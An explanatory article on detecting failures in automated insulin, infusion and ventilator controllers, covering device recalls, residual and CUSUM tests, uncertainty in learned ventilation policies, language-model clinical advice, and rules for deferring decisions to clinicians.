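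*Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice from Pinnacle Health, a New Zealand health network, explains that Ypso pumps running the CamAPS control software could reduce insulin in response to false low readings from the sensor. Blood sugar and ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, could then climb very high while the sensor still showed a low number. The notice also mentions intensive-care admissions with diabetic ketoacidosis, the dangerous result of this build-up, but does not specify whether those patients used pumps.

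Suppose a person's true blood sugar is 12 mmol/L but the sensor reads 5. The signal is present, recent and plausible, so simple checks don't detect the error. The controller cuts the insulin, as it should for a reading of 5, even though the patient's true level is high. A finger-prick test would expose the error, and a ketone test would give a separate warning that the body was short of insulin, but someone needs a reason to do either test. Medsafe's *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) told New Zealand users to check their sensors in November, but Pinnacle Health later reported that some people had apparently not received or understood the earlier notices. Health services were contacting about 1,800 users directly.

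A sensor can also read too high. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) reported an earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors that could do this, with two reported injuries. A controller relying on such a sensor could give too much insulin, which does harm faster than too little.

### Did the pump or ventilator deliver the dose?

What a controller orders can differ from what the patient receives. A pump that counts the turns of its motor may miss a leak further down the line. A ventilator's delivery is easier to check because much of the gas comes back. If the ventilator delivers 450 millilitres and the patient breathes out only 300, breath after breath, the circuit probably has a leak. An oxygen sensor in the circuit can also confirm that the gas blend matches the order.

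Pumps usually detect a blockage by the pressure it creates, which can take a long time at low rates. If the tubing and syringe can absorb half a millilitre before the pressure reaches the alarm level, a pump running at half a millilitre an hour will take an hour to sound the alarm. The FDA recommends that manufacturers test a pump's accuracy over periods no longer than the interval between the controller's updates. A pump's average rate over an hour can be accurate even if it delivers the drug in uneven pulses, and those pulses matter when the controller changes the rate every 12 seconds.

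Insulet's Omnipod 5 is a small insulin pump worn on the skin. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026), some pods had a tear in their internal tubing, so insulin leaked into the pod instead of reaching the user. If enough insulin leaked to short-circuit the electronics, the pod sounded a hazard alarm and stopped delivery, but a smaller leak could go unnoticed. The recall covered 1,240,115 units.

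The system could detect the leak only indirectly, through an alert that told users to check their blood sugar when glucose stayed high and the controller had given as much automatic insulin as its limits allowed. The glucose sensors were working normally. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice for these pods reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April 2026. A separate FDA notice with the same title concerns a tear just above the skin, with 24 serious injuries reported by 20 May. Users might notice wetness or the smell of insulin, which no sensor in the pump measures, and the FDA warned them not to rely only on alerts.

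Making the detector more sensitive can also put patients at risk, because false alarms can interrupt treatment. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report on an agency recall notice, describes Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detected blockages. Each false alarm suspended insulin until the user acknowledged it and restarted treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. That is more than twice the count for the larger Omnipod recall, but comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each device and for how long.

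The same pump had an earlier software problem, which the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* calls a false motor failure. The motor was apparently the one that vibrates the pump for alerts. MedTech Dive reported that the false fault stopped insulin delivery and was linked to four serious injuries. Designers should count the harm from false detections as carefully as the harm from missed ones, especially when detection automatically stops the drug.

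### Did the patient respond as predicted?

The simplest test uses the residual, the observed response minus the one that the controller's model predicts. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the prediction error gives a standardised residual:

z = (observed response − predicted response) / standard deviation

Suppose a dose increase is expected to raise mean arterial pressure by 8 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, but the pressure rises by only 1 mmHg. The z-score is then (1 − 8) / 3, or about −2.3.

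If the model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, a shortfall this large happens about 1% of the time. A controller with a seven-minute cycle completes about 205 cycles a day, so if it tested the response after each one, chance alone would produce about two such shortfalls per patient per day.

How seriously to take one result also depends on how common real failures are. Suppose that in 2% of cases the drug has no effect, perhaps because the line has come loose, so the expected rise is 0 with the same standard deviation of 3. A rise of 1 mmHg is about 14 times as likely in those cases as when the drug is working normally, so observing it raises the probability of failure from 2% to about 23%. This justifies a fresh measurement, a check of the pump and line, and some caution about the next increase, but not a diagnosis.

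A second independent result of the same size would raise the probability to about 81%, and a third to 98%. These figures are too high if the calculation leaves out another explanation, such as a patient who is less sensitive to noradrenaline than the model assumes. That patient's response will fall short every time, so the results aren't independent. A run of low responses is good evidence that the prediction is wrong, and enough reason to ask a clinician to investigate. The cause could be a leak, bleeding, worsening infection or an unsuitable model.

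The test is reliable only if its timing and standard deviation are right. With the 15-minute lag that Merouani and colleagues found, a test after seven minutes must use the response expected at seven minutes. If the true standard deviation for patients like this one is 5, the same shortfall gives a z of only −1.4, which is ordinary.

Small persistent errors need a different test, because no single result looks alarming. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls:

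Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k)

Here zₙ is the latest standardised residual, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, rises when responses fall short by more than k, and never drops below zero. When it reaches a threshold h, the device asks for help.

These calculations use k = 0.5 and h = 4, which are common textbook settings. If each dose increase raises the pressure by 5 mmHg instead of 8, every z is −1. No single result reaches a cut-off of −2.3, but each adds 0.5 to the sum, which reaches 4 at the eighth increase. In the original example, where the pressure rises by only 1 mmHg each time, the sum goes from 1.8 to 3.7 to 5.5 and crosses the threshold at the third increase.

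With independent, normally distributed errors, this running sum gives a false alarm about once in 340 results, compared with once in 100 for a single cut-off of −2.33. It also detects a steady shortfall of one standard deviation after about 8 results on average, rather than 11. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, can detect responses that are too strong. For heparin, however, three results could take 18 hours if staff test clotting every six hours, so the running sum is a poor substitute for a prompt repeat test.

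Models that adapt to the patient can hide a fault. If a pump slowly starts to leak, the model may lower its estimate of the patient's sensitivity to the drug, and so predict a weaker response. The residuals then shrink back towards zero while the leak continues. The device should therefore also monitor the sensitivity estimate and alert a clinician if it moves outside a believable range.

### When the controller hides the deterioration

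A controller that works well can keep a vital sign steady while the patient gets worse. The FDA warns that the usual monitor alarm may then stay silent, and that staff lose the clue they would get from raising the dose themselves. For example, a nurse who has raised a patient's noradrenaline five times in one morning knows that something is wrong.

In this illustrative case, a patient is slowly bleeding. The pump's maximum rate is 4 mg an hour, and the pressure alarm sounds below 60 mmHg.

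| Time | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Noradrenaline (mg an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 71 | 1.0 |
| 11:00 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 12:00 | 70 | 2.0 |
| 13:00 | 69 | 2.8 |
| 14:00 | 68 | 4.0, the maximum |
| 14:30 | 59 | 4.0 |

The pressure alarm sounds at about 14:30, when the pump can deliver no more. A request for help triggered when the dose had doubled since the last clinical review would have come at noon. Merouani and colleagues' approval rule, which requires two successive 20% increases, would never have applied, because the rate rises by only about 4% every seven minutes. The device has to compare the current dose with the dose when a clinician last assessed the patient, because it would miss a slow rise if it compared each dose only with the one before.

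Ventilators can hide trouble in the same way. A patient with an SpO2 of 94% on 40% oxygen is in a very different state from one with the same SpO2 on 80%. Dividing SpO2 by the oxygen fraction shows the difference, giving 235 for the first patient and about 118 for the second. INTELLiVENT-ASV's steps of 10% every 30 seconds could take oxygen from 40% to above 80% in about four minutes. A large fall in treatment can also be a warning sign. If tube feeding stops, an insulin controller may keep blood sugar in range by cutting the dose almost to nothing, and staff should know this before blood sugar goes low.

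Time at maximum output needs its own trigger, as it did for insulin, because the system has effectively lost control by then. In the bleeding patient, a trigger after ten minutes at the maximum would call someone at 14:10, 20 minutes before the pressure alarm. This warning is late, but it would also catch a patient who deteriorated too quickly, or started from too high a dose, for the doubling rule to help.

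A PID controller's integral term keeps growing while the pump is at its limit and cannot respond. If the pressure is 10 mmHg too low for 20 minutes, the term gains 200 mmHg-minutes. Once a transfusion brings the pressure back, this stored error keeps the dose too high until an equal error in the other direction cancels it, which takes 20 minutes at 10 mmHg above target. Engineers call this integral windup and usually prevent it by not accumulating error while the output is at its limit.

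### Errors that pass every check

A plausible reading with a constant error can pass all of these tests. Blood pressure measured through an arterial line depends on the height of the transducer, the part that converts pressure into an electrical signal. If the transducer hangs about 13 centimetres too low, the monitor reads roughly 10 mmHg too high. A true pressure of 60 then appears as 70, in the middle of the target range. When a dose increase raises the true pressure by 8, the reading also rises by 8, so the residual is zero. The dose may also be steady and well below any trigger for treatment intensity. A cuff on the arm could reveal the error, as could a nurse who noticed the transducer's height.

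Patients can also be harmed in ways the device doesn't measure. Noradrenaline can keep blood pressure at 70 while narrowing the vessels that supply the fingers or gut so much that tissue starts to die. A patient on heparin can have a clotting result on target while bleeding into the abdomen. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider a drug's effects beyond the controlled variable, such as the fall in blood pressure from anaesthetics or the weaker breathing caused by opioids. More sensors would catch some of these effects. To catch the rest, someone has to examine the patient at set times, whether or not the device has asked for help. The interval between examinations determines how long such harm can go unnoticed.

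## Measuring how uncertain a learned treatment policy is

A controller can give a poor order even when every sensor is accurate and the ventilator delivers exactly what was ordered. This is a particular risk with policies learned from past records, because few patients in those records may have received the treatment the policy recommends. Researchers have several ways to measure how uncertain such a policy is, but no real patient has yet received a ventilator setting from any of the learned policies they studied.

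### Why an untried treatment can look like the best one

Most of these policies use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a for a patient in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. The algorithm moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the patient's next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The "max" is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state.

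Taking that maximum causes overestimates because it favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. Suppose ten ventilator settings are all truly worth 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 0.81. The algorithm uses this overestimate in the target for the previous state, so the error spreads to earlier steps of the treatment. Errors tend to be largest for actions with the fewest records, so those actions often have the highest estimates. A program learning from old records can't correct this by trying the action and lowering its estimate after a poor result, as a program learning a video game would.

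Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, found that a standard Q-learning method overestimated the value of ventilator settings. The highest possible total reward was 1, for a patient who survived, but the method's average estimates were above 1, especially for unusual patients.

One common remedy, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, also removed every combination of settings that never appeared in their records, which cut the choices from 26,880 to 1,870. This rules out combinations that clinicians avoid, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, but keeps any dangerous combination that a clinician used.

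Neither remedy corrects for confounding. Doctors give the most oxygen to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die, so a policy may learn that oxygen is harmful. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that the records only partly capture why the sickest patients were treated differently. More records with the same gaps would not help. Zhao therefore warns against treating a conservative algorithm as proof of clinical safety.

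### Asking several models

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the records. Where there are plenty of data, the models should reach similar answers. Where data are scarce, they have more freedom to differ. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of their estimates:

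σ² = (1/N) · Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)²

Here N is the number of models, Qᵢ is one model's estimate, and Q̄ is the average.

Suppose five models estimate the value of one ventilator setting at 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63, and of another at 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. The second has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.61, but its standard deviation is 0.22 against 0.01. A cautious policy could rank settings by the average minus one standard deviation. That gives 0.60 for the first and 0.43 for the second, so the policy would choose the first.

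Agreement between the models can be misleading because they all learn from the same records. If confounding makes a treatment look better than it is, all five can be wrong together. The spread between them also doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty, since all five can agree that 60% of similar patients survive while the outcome for any one patient remains uncertain.

Ensembles also take more computing time, as *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and the extra models don't always help. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports that using a five-model ensemble to screen out unreliable predictions brought no noticeable improvement in simulated running tasks, possibly because five models were too few.

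### Recognising unfamiliar patients and treatments

Out-of-distribution detection looks for cases unlike those in the training data. The simplest version checks each measurement separately. Eghbali and colleagues called a patient unusual if any starting value fell in the top or bottom 1% for that measurement. This rule flagged 5,942 people, about a fifth of the total. It would catch a patient with an extremely low blood pH, but it could miss one with both liver and kidney failure, like the patient in the heparin example, if each blood test was only moderately abnormal.

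A better detector judges the patient and the treatment together. Yousuf and colleagues trained a model to estimate how likely each pairing of patient state and ventilator settings was in their records, then scored the pairings that each of three policies would produce. More negative scores mean less familiar pairings. The policy with the highest estimated benefit, which used an ensemble to lower uncertain value estimates, also made the least familiar choices, so its estimate had the least support in the records. It scored −38.1, against −0.4 for a policy designed to stay close to recorded practice.

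Comparing only how often each tidal volume (the size of a breath) was chosen would have missed much of this. Yousuf and colleagues plotted these frequencies for clinicians and the policies, and the plots looked alike. But two policies can use small breaths equally often and give them to different patients. When the team took each patient's condition into account in scoring tidal volume, the ensemble policy scored −168, compared with −12 for the policy that stayed closer to clinical practice.

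It also matters whether the patient or the treatment is unfamiliar. If the policy would give a typical patient an unusual setting, it can choose a more common one instead, but if the patient is unlike anyone in the records, it has no well-supported setting to choose.

### Calibration without a right answer

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of needing a ventilator, about 80 of them should need one. A well-calibrated model can still be useless for deciding which patient needs a doctor. In a unit where 20% of patients die, a model that gives everyone a 20% risk of death is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between patients.

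Researchers often have no right answer to check a treatment policy against. If the policy selects a PEEP of 10 and the doctor chose 5, the record contains only the outcome at 5. But it also contains the doctor's choice, so researchers can check a model that predicts clinicians' choices. Eghbali and colleagues built their method, ConformalDQN, around such a model.

### ConformalDQN, step by step

Eghbali and colleagues used 29,270 ventilated patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston medical centre. They divided each patient's first 72 hours into four-hour windows and described the patient with 44 variables. The policy chose among seven ranges each for tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2, giving 343 possible combinations. Because it makes one decision every four hours, the policy resembles a doctor's periodic review more than the rapid adjustments of INTELLiVENT-ASV.

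They assigned 17,562 patients to training, 2,927 each to validation and calibration, and 5,854 to the final test. One network learned the value of each combination, and another learned the probability that clinicians would choose it.

Conformal prediction then turns those probabilities into a shortlist. Each calibration case gets a score:

score = 1 − estimated probability of the action the clinicians took

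A high score means the clinicians did something the network thought unlikely. For n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

With 99 cases and an allowed error of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when sorted with the 99 old scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

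Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.93. The shortlist then contains every combination with a probability of at least 0.07. These three are illustrative:

| Combination | Probability that clinicians would choose it | Score | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Ordinary Q-learning would choose C, which has the highest estimated value and probably the fewest records. ConformalDQN removes C and chooses B, the better of the two that remain.

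If no combination of settings passes the threshold, ConformalDQN goes back to ordinary Q-learning and picks the highest value among all 343 combinations. This is a serious flaw for a device that acts alone, because it drops the method's only protection against inflated values when the network has rated no combination as a likely choice for the patient. A bedside version should ask a clinician instead.

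Eghbali and colleagues compared the policies using fitted Q-evaluation, which trains another model on the records to estimate how patients would have fared under a given policy. The value was 0.639 for ConformalDQN, 0.581 for DeepVent (an earlier policy using conservative Q-learning) and 0.491 for the physicians. They converted these values into estimated 90-day survival of 83.9%, 81.7% and 74.9%. No patient was treated under ConformalDQN, so its nine-point gain in survival over the physicians, which would be remarkable, is only an estimate.

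For the unusual patients, the average values from ConformalDQN and DeepVent stayed below 1, while those from ordinary Q-learning did not. This check is useful for catching gross overestimation, but a value below 1 can still be far too high. The test was also fairly easy. The four groups contain all 29,270 patients, so the unusual ones came from the same hospital as the rest, and the paper describes no step to keep them out of training. It also doesn't report how often the shortlist included the clinicians' choice for these patients, which would have tested the method's guarantee directly.

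### What the guarantee covers

The shortlist is guaranteed to contain the clinicians' action in at least a chosen share of cases. The paper calls this action an "optimal behavioral action", but the calibration set records only what clinicians did. If they often gave breaths that were too large, the shortlist would include those breaths.

Settings that are usually good may still not suit a particular patient. ConformalDQN tended to choose a PEEP of 0 to 5 cmH2O and about 55% oxygen, close to the physicians' usual practice. A patient with ARDS who needs that much oxygen may well need a higher PEEP, and a setting could pass the filter without ruling that out.

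A lower error rate doesn't necessarily make the policy safer. It gives a stronger guarantee that the shortlist will include the clinicians' action, but this requires a longer shortlist, which admits more unusual treatments. With 99 cases, lowering the rate from 10% to 1% makes the threshold the largest score. If that score is 0.99, combination C in the table passes, and the policy chooses it. Eghbali and colleagues chose 15% because the policy performed best at that setting, so the figure doesn't represent a level of risk that clinicians had agreed to accept.

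The guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose one patient in ten is a rare case, and the shortlist contains the clinicians' action for 94% of common cases and 54% of rare ones. The overall figure is 90%, but the shortlist omits the clinicians' action for almost half of the rare cases, the patients who most need the method. Eghbali and colleagues suggest a future version that adapts to the patient's condition.

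Conformal prediction also assumes exchangeability, meaning roughly that the new case could have been any one of the calibration cases. The calibration set has 23,605 windows from only 2,927 patients, and successive windows from the same patient are similar, so it contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The assumption can fail altogether at a different hospital. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that intensive-care doctors in Aachen set PEEP between 9 and 13 cmH2O more than half the time. A shortlist calibrated in Boston might exclude some of their routine choices. The policy itself can also change the population, because once it sets the ventilator, patients may reach states that the clinicians in the records would have avoided.

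*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) uses a different guarantee, setting its threshold to control the average rate of unsafe decisions. This is closer to what a hospital wants, but someone must first define and label unsafe decisions, and the guarantee still holds only on average.

### How little past records can settle

A survival estimate from past records has much the same weakness as the policy it judges. Fitted Q-evaluation has to guess the results of treatments that few patients received. The main alternative, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in their care:

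w = Π [probability under the policy ÷ probability under the clinicians]

Few patients match a policy for long. If each of 18 four-hourly decisions had an independent 50% chance of matching, only about one patient in 262,000 would match throughout. The effective sample size shows how much information is left after weighting:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports the effective sample size for 500 sepsis patients. For one learned policy it was just one, because a single patient carried 99.98% of the total weight. The average over all 500 would have reflected that patient's outcome almost entirely, however precise it looked.

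Large databases don't necessarily solve this. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of a stroke registry with 129,000 patients, cites earlier work in which the most common treatment outnumbered the rarest by up to 6,400 to 1. It also warns about using an observed outcome as the reward, since patients who were initially less ill tend to do better whatever treatment they receive.

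Assumptions about rare treatments can determine the result of an evaluation. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment built from hospital records. Only 2,238 of its 17,825 pairings of patient state and treatment have enough records to estimate what happens next. By default, the environment gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common ones for that state. Under this rule, choosing treatments at random leads to 78% survival, the same as the clinicians' choices. If rare treatments are instead assumed to be fatal, survival falls to 1% for random choices and 42% for the clinicians' choices.

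Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range that covers every possible assumption. For random treatment, the range is 0.8% to 99.7%. One policy then counts as better than another only if its worst case beats the other's best case. Only 6.6% of comparisons involving a policy that sometimes used rare treatments met this standard. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than the common ones raised the share to 46.3%. Policies that used only well-recorded treatments had a single value instead of a range, which is a good argument for restricting a device to such treatments, although the accuracy of that value still depends on the quality of the records.

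### A transformer policy on simulated patients

Yu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing their policy on digital twins, computer models of a patient's heart and lungs that respond to each change in the ventilator. The policy, T-CQL, combines conservative Q-learning with a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, here the patient's recent history. They trained it on the records of 11,585 patients, then had it adjust five ventilator settings on 98 twins, whose characteristics came from a range calibrated on patients in Aachen.

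A twin passed if its blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure all met safety targets. The paper's percentages correspond to the whole numbers of twins below.

| Policy | Estimated value from past records | Twins meeting all targets, of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43 (44%) |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41 (42%) |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34 (35%) |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47 (48%) |

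DeepVent's estimated value on past records was far higher than the clinicians', but it did clearly worse than they did on the twins. A hospital that chose it for that estimate would have chosen badly, at least if the twins are realistic. T-CQL came first on both measures, but it beat the clinicians by only four simulated patients, and more than half of its twins missed a target. The clinicians' row also comes from a policy derived from old records, so no doctor treated the twins.

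T-CQL also produces an uncertainty signal. It calculates how much one of the network's outputs varies across the patient's recent history, and during training it penalises rarely used actions more heavily when that variation is high. Yu and colleagues suggest that the signal could also serve as a warning flag, which is plausible but untested. The training objective does not tie the signal to the size of the policy's errors, and the signal might flag a familiar patient whose condition is changing fast but miss a stable, very unusual one. A next step would be to test whether the flag appeared more often in the 51 twins that missed a target.

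### IntelliLung's hidden recommendations

Yousuf and colleagues' 2025 paper, part of the European IntelliLung project, used records from 12,572 patients in three databases and left measuring the system's confidence to future work. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's next step, a study that runs the software on live data from 530 patients. Clinicians can't see its recommendations, and nobody applies them. Recruitment began in May 2025 and should finish at the end of 2027.

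The study will measure how much of the time the clinicians' settings fall within the ranges the software recommends. Theilen and colleagues say that agreement does not measure correctness, and they set no pass mark. The study can still show whether the software can handle late, missing and unfamiliar data, which researchers can clean up or exclude when they work from old records.

### Language models that doubt, or don't

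Some newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to advise on treatment. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*, split the work of a ventilator adviser among several modules that run on these models. One module decides whether to adjust the settings or hold them. It can hold them because they are acceptable or because there is too little evidence to change them safely. Someone should come to the bedside only in the second case.

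Li and colleagues replayed intensive-care records and measured how closely the system predicted the next recorded setting. Clinicians also rated 100 cycles of advice. The full system running on GPT-5.2 scored 4.1 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5.2 alone. The team tested versions without waveform images or clinicians' preferences, but none without the hold-or-adjust step, so that step's contribution is unknown. No patient was treated on the system's advice.

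Using a language model's own estimate as a trigger is riskier. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026), Zeng and Zhang asked models to estimate the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They used 6,580 snapshots from 2,000 patients and tested each model with and without its previous estimate in the prompt. Including that estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average error rose in all eight open models they tested.

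They then kept the patient's measurements fixed and changed only the previous estimate given to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. Suppose a device calls a doctor when the estimated risk reaches 50%. With identical measurements, a patient might be rated at 35% after an earlier estimate of 10% and at 61% after an earlier estimate of 90%, so the device would call a doctor only in the second case.

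Estimates from the main model, Qwen3-8B, also rose more after strong signs of worsening (45 points) than they fell after matching signs of improvement (26 points). A trigger based on these estimates could keep calling staff about a patient who was recovering.

The estimates were poor to begin with. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.281 without its previous estimate and 0.284 with it. Zeng and Zhang used general and medical models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, none of them trained for this task, so larger or specialised models may do better.

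Average error rose slightly when the model was told that its earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated. A stricter rule kept a revision only when the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. The revisions it kept were more reliable, but they made up under 6% of predictions, and average error was no lower than when the model did not use its past estimates. For a trigger, it is sensible to get a fresh estimate each time, without showing the model its last answer, and to check these estimates against actual outcomes before relying on them.

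Rule checks, like the dose limits on a pump, don't depend on the model's confidence. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) put language models' clinical advice through five checks, including whether it was complete and whether the model had exceeded its authority. In 2,935 scenarios from three hospital sites, no output that broke the rules got through when the system could pass doubtful cases to a clinician.

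An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the outputs. Of the 30 that had passed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. All five contained reasoning errors, such as a misread laboratory result or an unsuitable drug. With one reviewer and 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 34%. Wu and colleagues also tried a separate critic model to decide which outputs needed closer handling. It scored 0.632 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, below their target of 0.70.

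A system can therefore reasonably call a clinician when its confidence is low, but high confidence should never cancel a call that the patient's measurements or a rising dose have already triggered.

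## Choosing when to interrupt a clinician

A device that can estimate its chance of being wrong still needs a cut-off above which it calls a clinician. Setting that cut-off means comparing the harm a call would prevent with the disruption it would cause.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the machine's intended action is wrong, and H the harm if it is wrong and nobody steps in. Let q be the probability that a clinician who is asked for help prevents that harm. Let C be the harm from interrupting the clinician, and D the harm from delaying treatment while the machine waits for an answer.

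If the machine acts alone, the expected harm is p · H. If it asks, some harm remains because the clinician won't always prevent it, so the expected cost is p · (1 − q) · H + C + D. Asking is better when

p · q · H > C + D

or, put as a threshold,

p > (C + D) ÷ (q · H)

Suppose the harm counts as 100, a clinician would prevent it 80% of the time, and an interruption counts as 2. With no delay, the threshold is 2 ÷ 80, or 2.5%. If waiting also delays a dose the patient needs, and that delay counts as 3, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25%. If a machine can take a safe temporary step while it waits, the delay does less harm and the machine can ask more often.

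The rule assumes that asking never makes things worse. But a hurried doctor may change a correct dose to a wrong one. If that happens in 1% of the cases where the machine was right, and does the same harm as a machine error, the threshold without delay rises from 2.5% to 3.7%.

The value of q also depends on time. If harm will occur in five minutes and nobody can reach the bedside for ten, q is close to zero. At a q of 0.02, the threshold in the example reaches 100%, so the rule never recommends asking. The machine's action may still be unsafe, but a call can't protect this patient, so the device needs some other protection.

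The result depends on the judgement that the error is 50 times as bad as an interruption. For a dose that could cause brain damage, 50 seems far too low. At 1,000 times, the threshold falls to 0.125%, a probability that few learned systems could estimate reliably.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The cost rule extends an older idea, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Under the usual form of Chow's rule, a classifier declines when its chance of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. The cost rule reduces to this when there is no delay and the clinician always prevents the harm. If declining costs 2 and an error costs 100, the classifier answers only if it is at least 98% confident.

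Chow's rule does not depend on who handles the case next. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) describes how later researchers developed learning to defer, in which the system hands a case to someone who may do better instead of only rejecting it. In the standard version, the system defers when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. If the system is 70% confident and clinicians get similar cases right 60% of the time, it keeps the case, even though most versions of Chow's rule would reject it at that confidence.

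*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) applied this to the choice of antibiotic for urinary infections. Laboratory tests later showed whether each drug would have worked. One version of the policy left cases to doctors where doctors usually choose well. Each infection required a single decision, with a clear result a few days later, whereas an infusion or a ventilator needs a long series of decisions, each of which affects the patient's state at the next.

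### Why asking case by case fails in continuing treatment

Suppose a machine adjusts an infusion every five minutes, and each adjustment has an independent 1% chance of causing the harm in the example. Each risk is below the 2.5% threshold, so the machine never interrupts the clinician. Over two hours it makes 24 adjustments, and the chance that at least one causes harm is about 21%. If a single review at the start could prevent 80% of that harm, its expected benefit would be more than eight times the burden of the interruption.

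The rule can also trigger requests too often. If the risk stays at 3%, the machine sends 24 requests in two hours, possibly all about the same problem.

A decision can also look harmless from its immediate result but lead to a state that is hard to recover from. By the time the next step looks risky, a clinician may have little chance of preventing the harm.

### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, designed a method for such series of decisions. Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD) takes a fixed machine policy and past records from the place where the machine will work. At each step, it compares letting the machine act now with letting the clinician act now. Either way, the machine can act or ask at later steps. SLTD asks now if

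P(V_wait < V_ask − c) > τ

V_wait is the total future reward if the machine acts now, V_ask is the total if the clinician acts instead, c is the penalty for asking, and τ is the probability threshold for asking.

To estimate the probability, SLTD learns from the records how patients change at each time step. It then draws many plausible versions of those changes and works backwards from the end of treatment. Suppose it draws 100 versions, and asking now is better by more than c in 62 of them. The machine asks if τ is 50%, but if τ is 70% it carries on and checks again at the next step. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller c in critical care than in long-term care, so that the machine asks more readily.

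The first test of SLTD used an artificial problem with eight states and 15 steps. One state carried a penalty of 5, and the others earned a reward of 1. In three of the rewarding states, the machine's policy tended to choose actions that led towards the penalty. SLTD asked for help in those three states, while a version that considered only the immediate reward asked only after reaching the penalty state.

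They also used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which each patient's characteristics gradually changed into another patient's over 24 hours, and records of 32,960 people with HIV. Deferring meant adopting a therapy proposed by guidelines in the first HIV test and by collaborating clinicians in the second. The rewards below include no deduction for asking, and they are comparable only within a row.

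| Test | Machine alone | Clinician's policy alone | Short-sighted version | SLTD | Steps at which SLTD deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.58 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.82 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.67 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.59 | 8.75 | 46% |

SLTD had the highest reward in every row, but its lead over the clinician's policy in the first HIV case was within the margin of error. Looking ahead added almost nothing in the diabetes simulator, probably because insulin's effect shows up quickly there. Looking ahead should matter more where harm builds up slowly, as when a ventilator overstretches the lungs.

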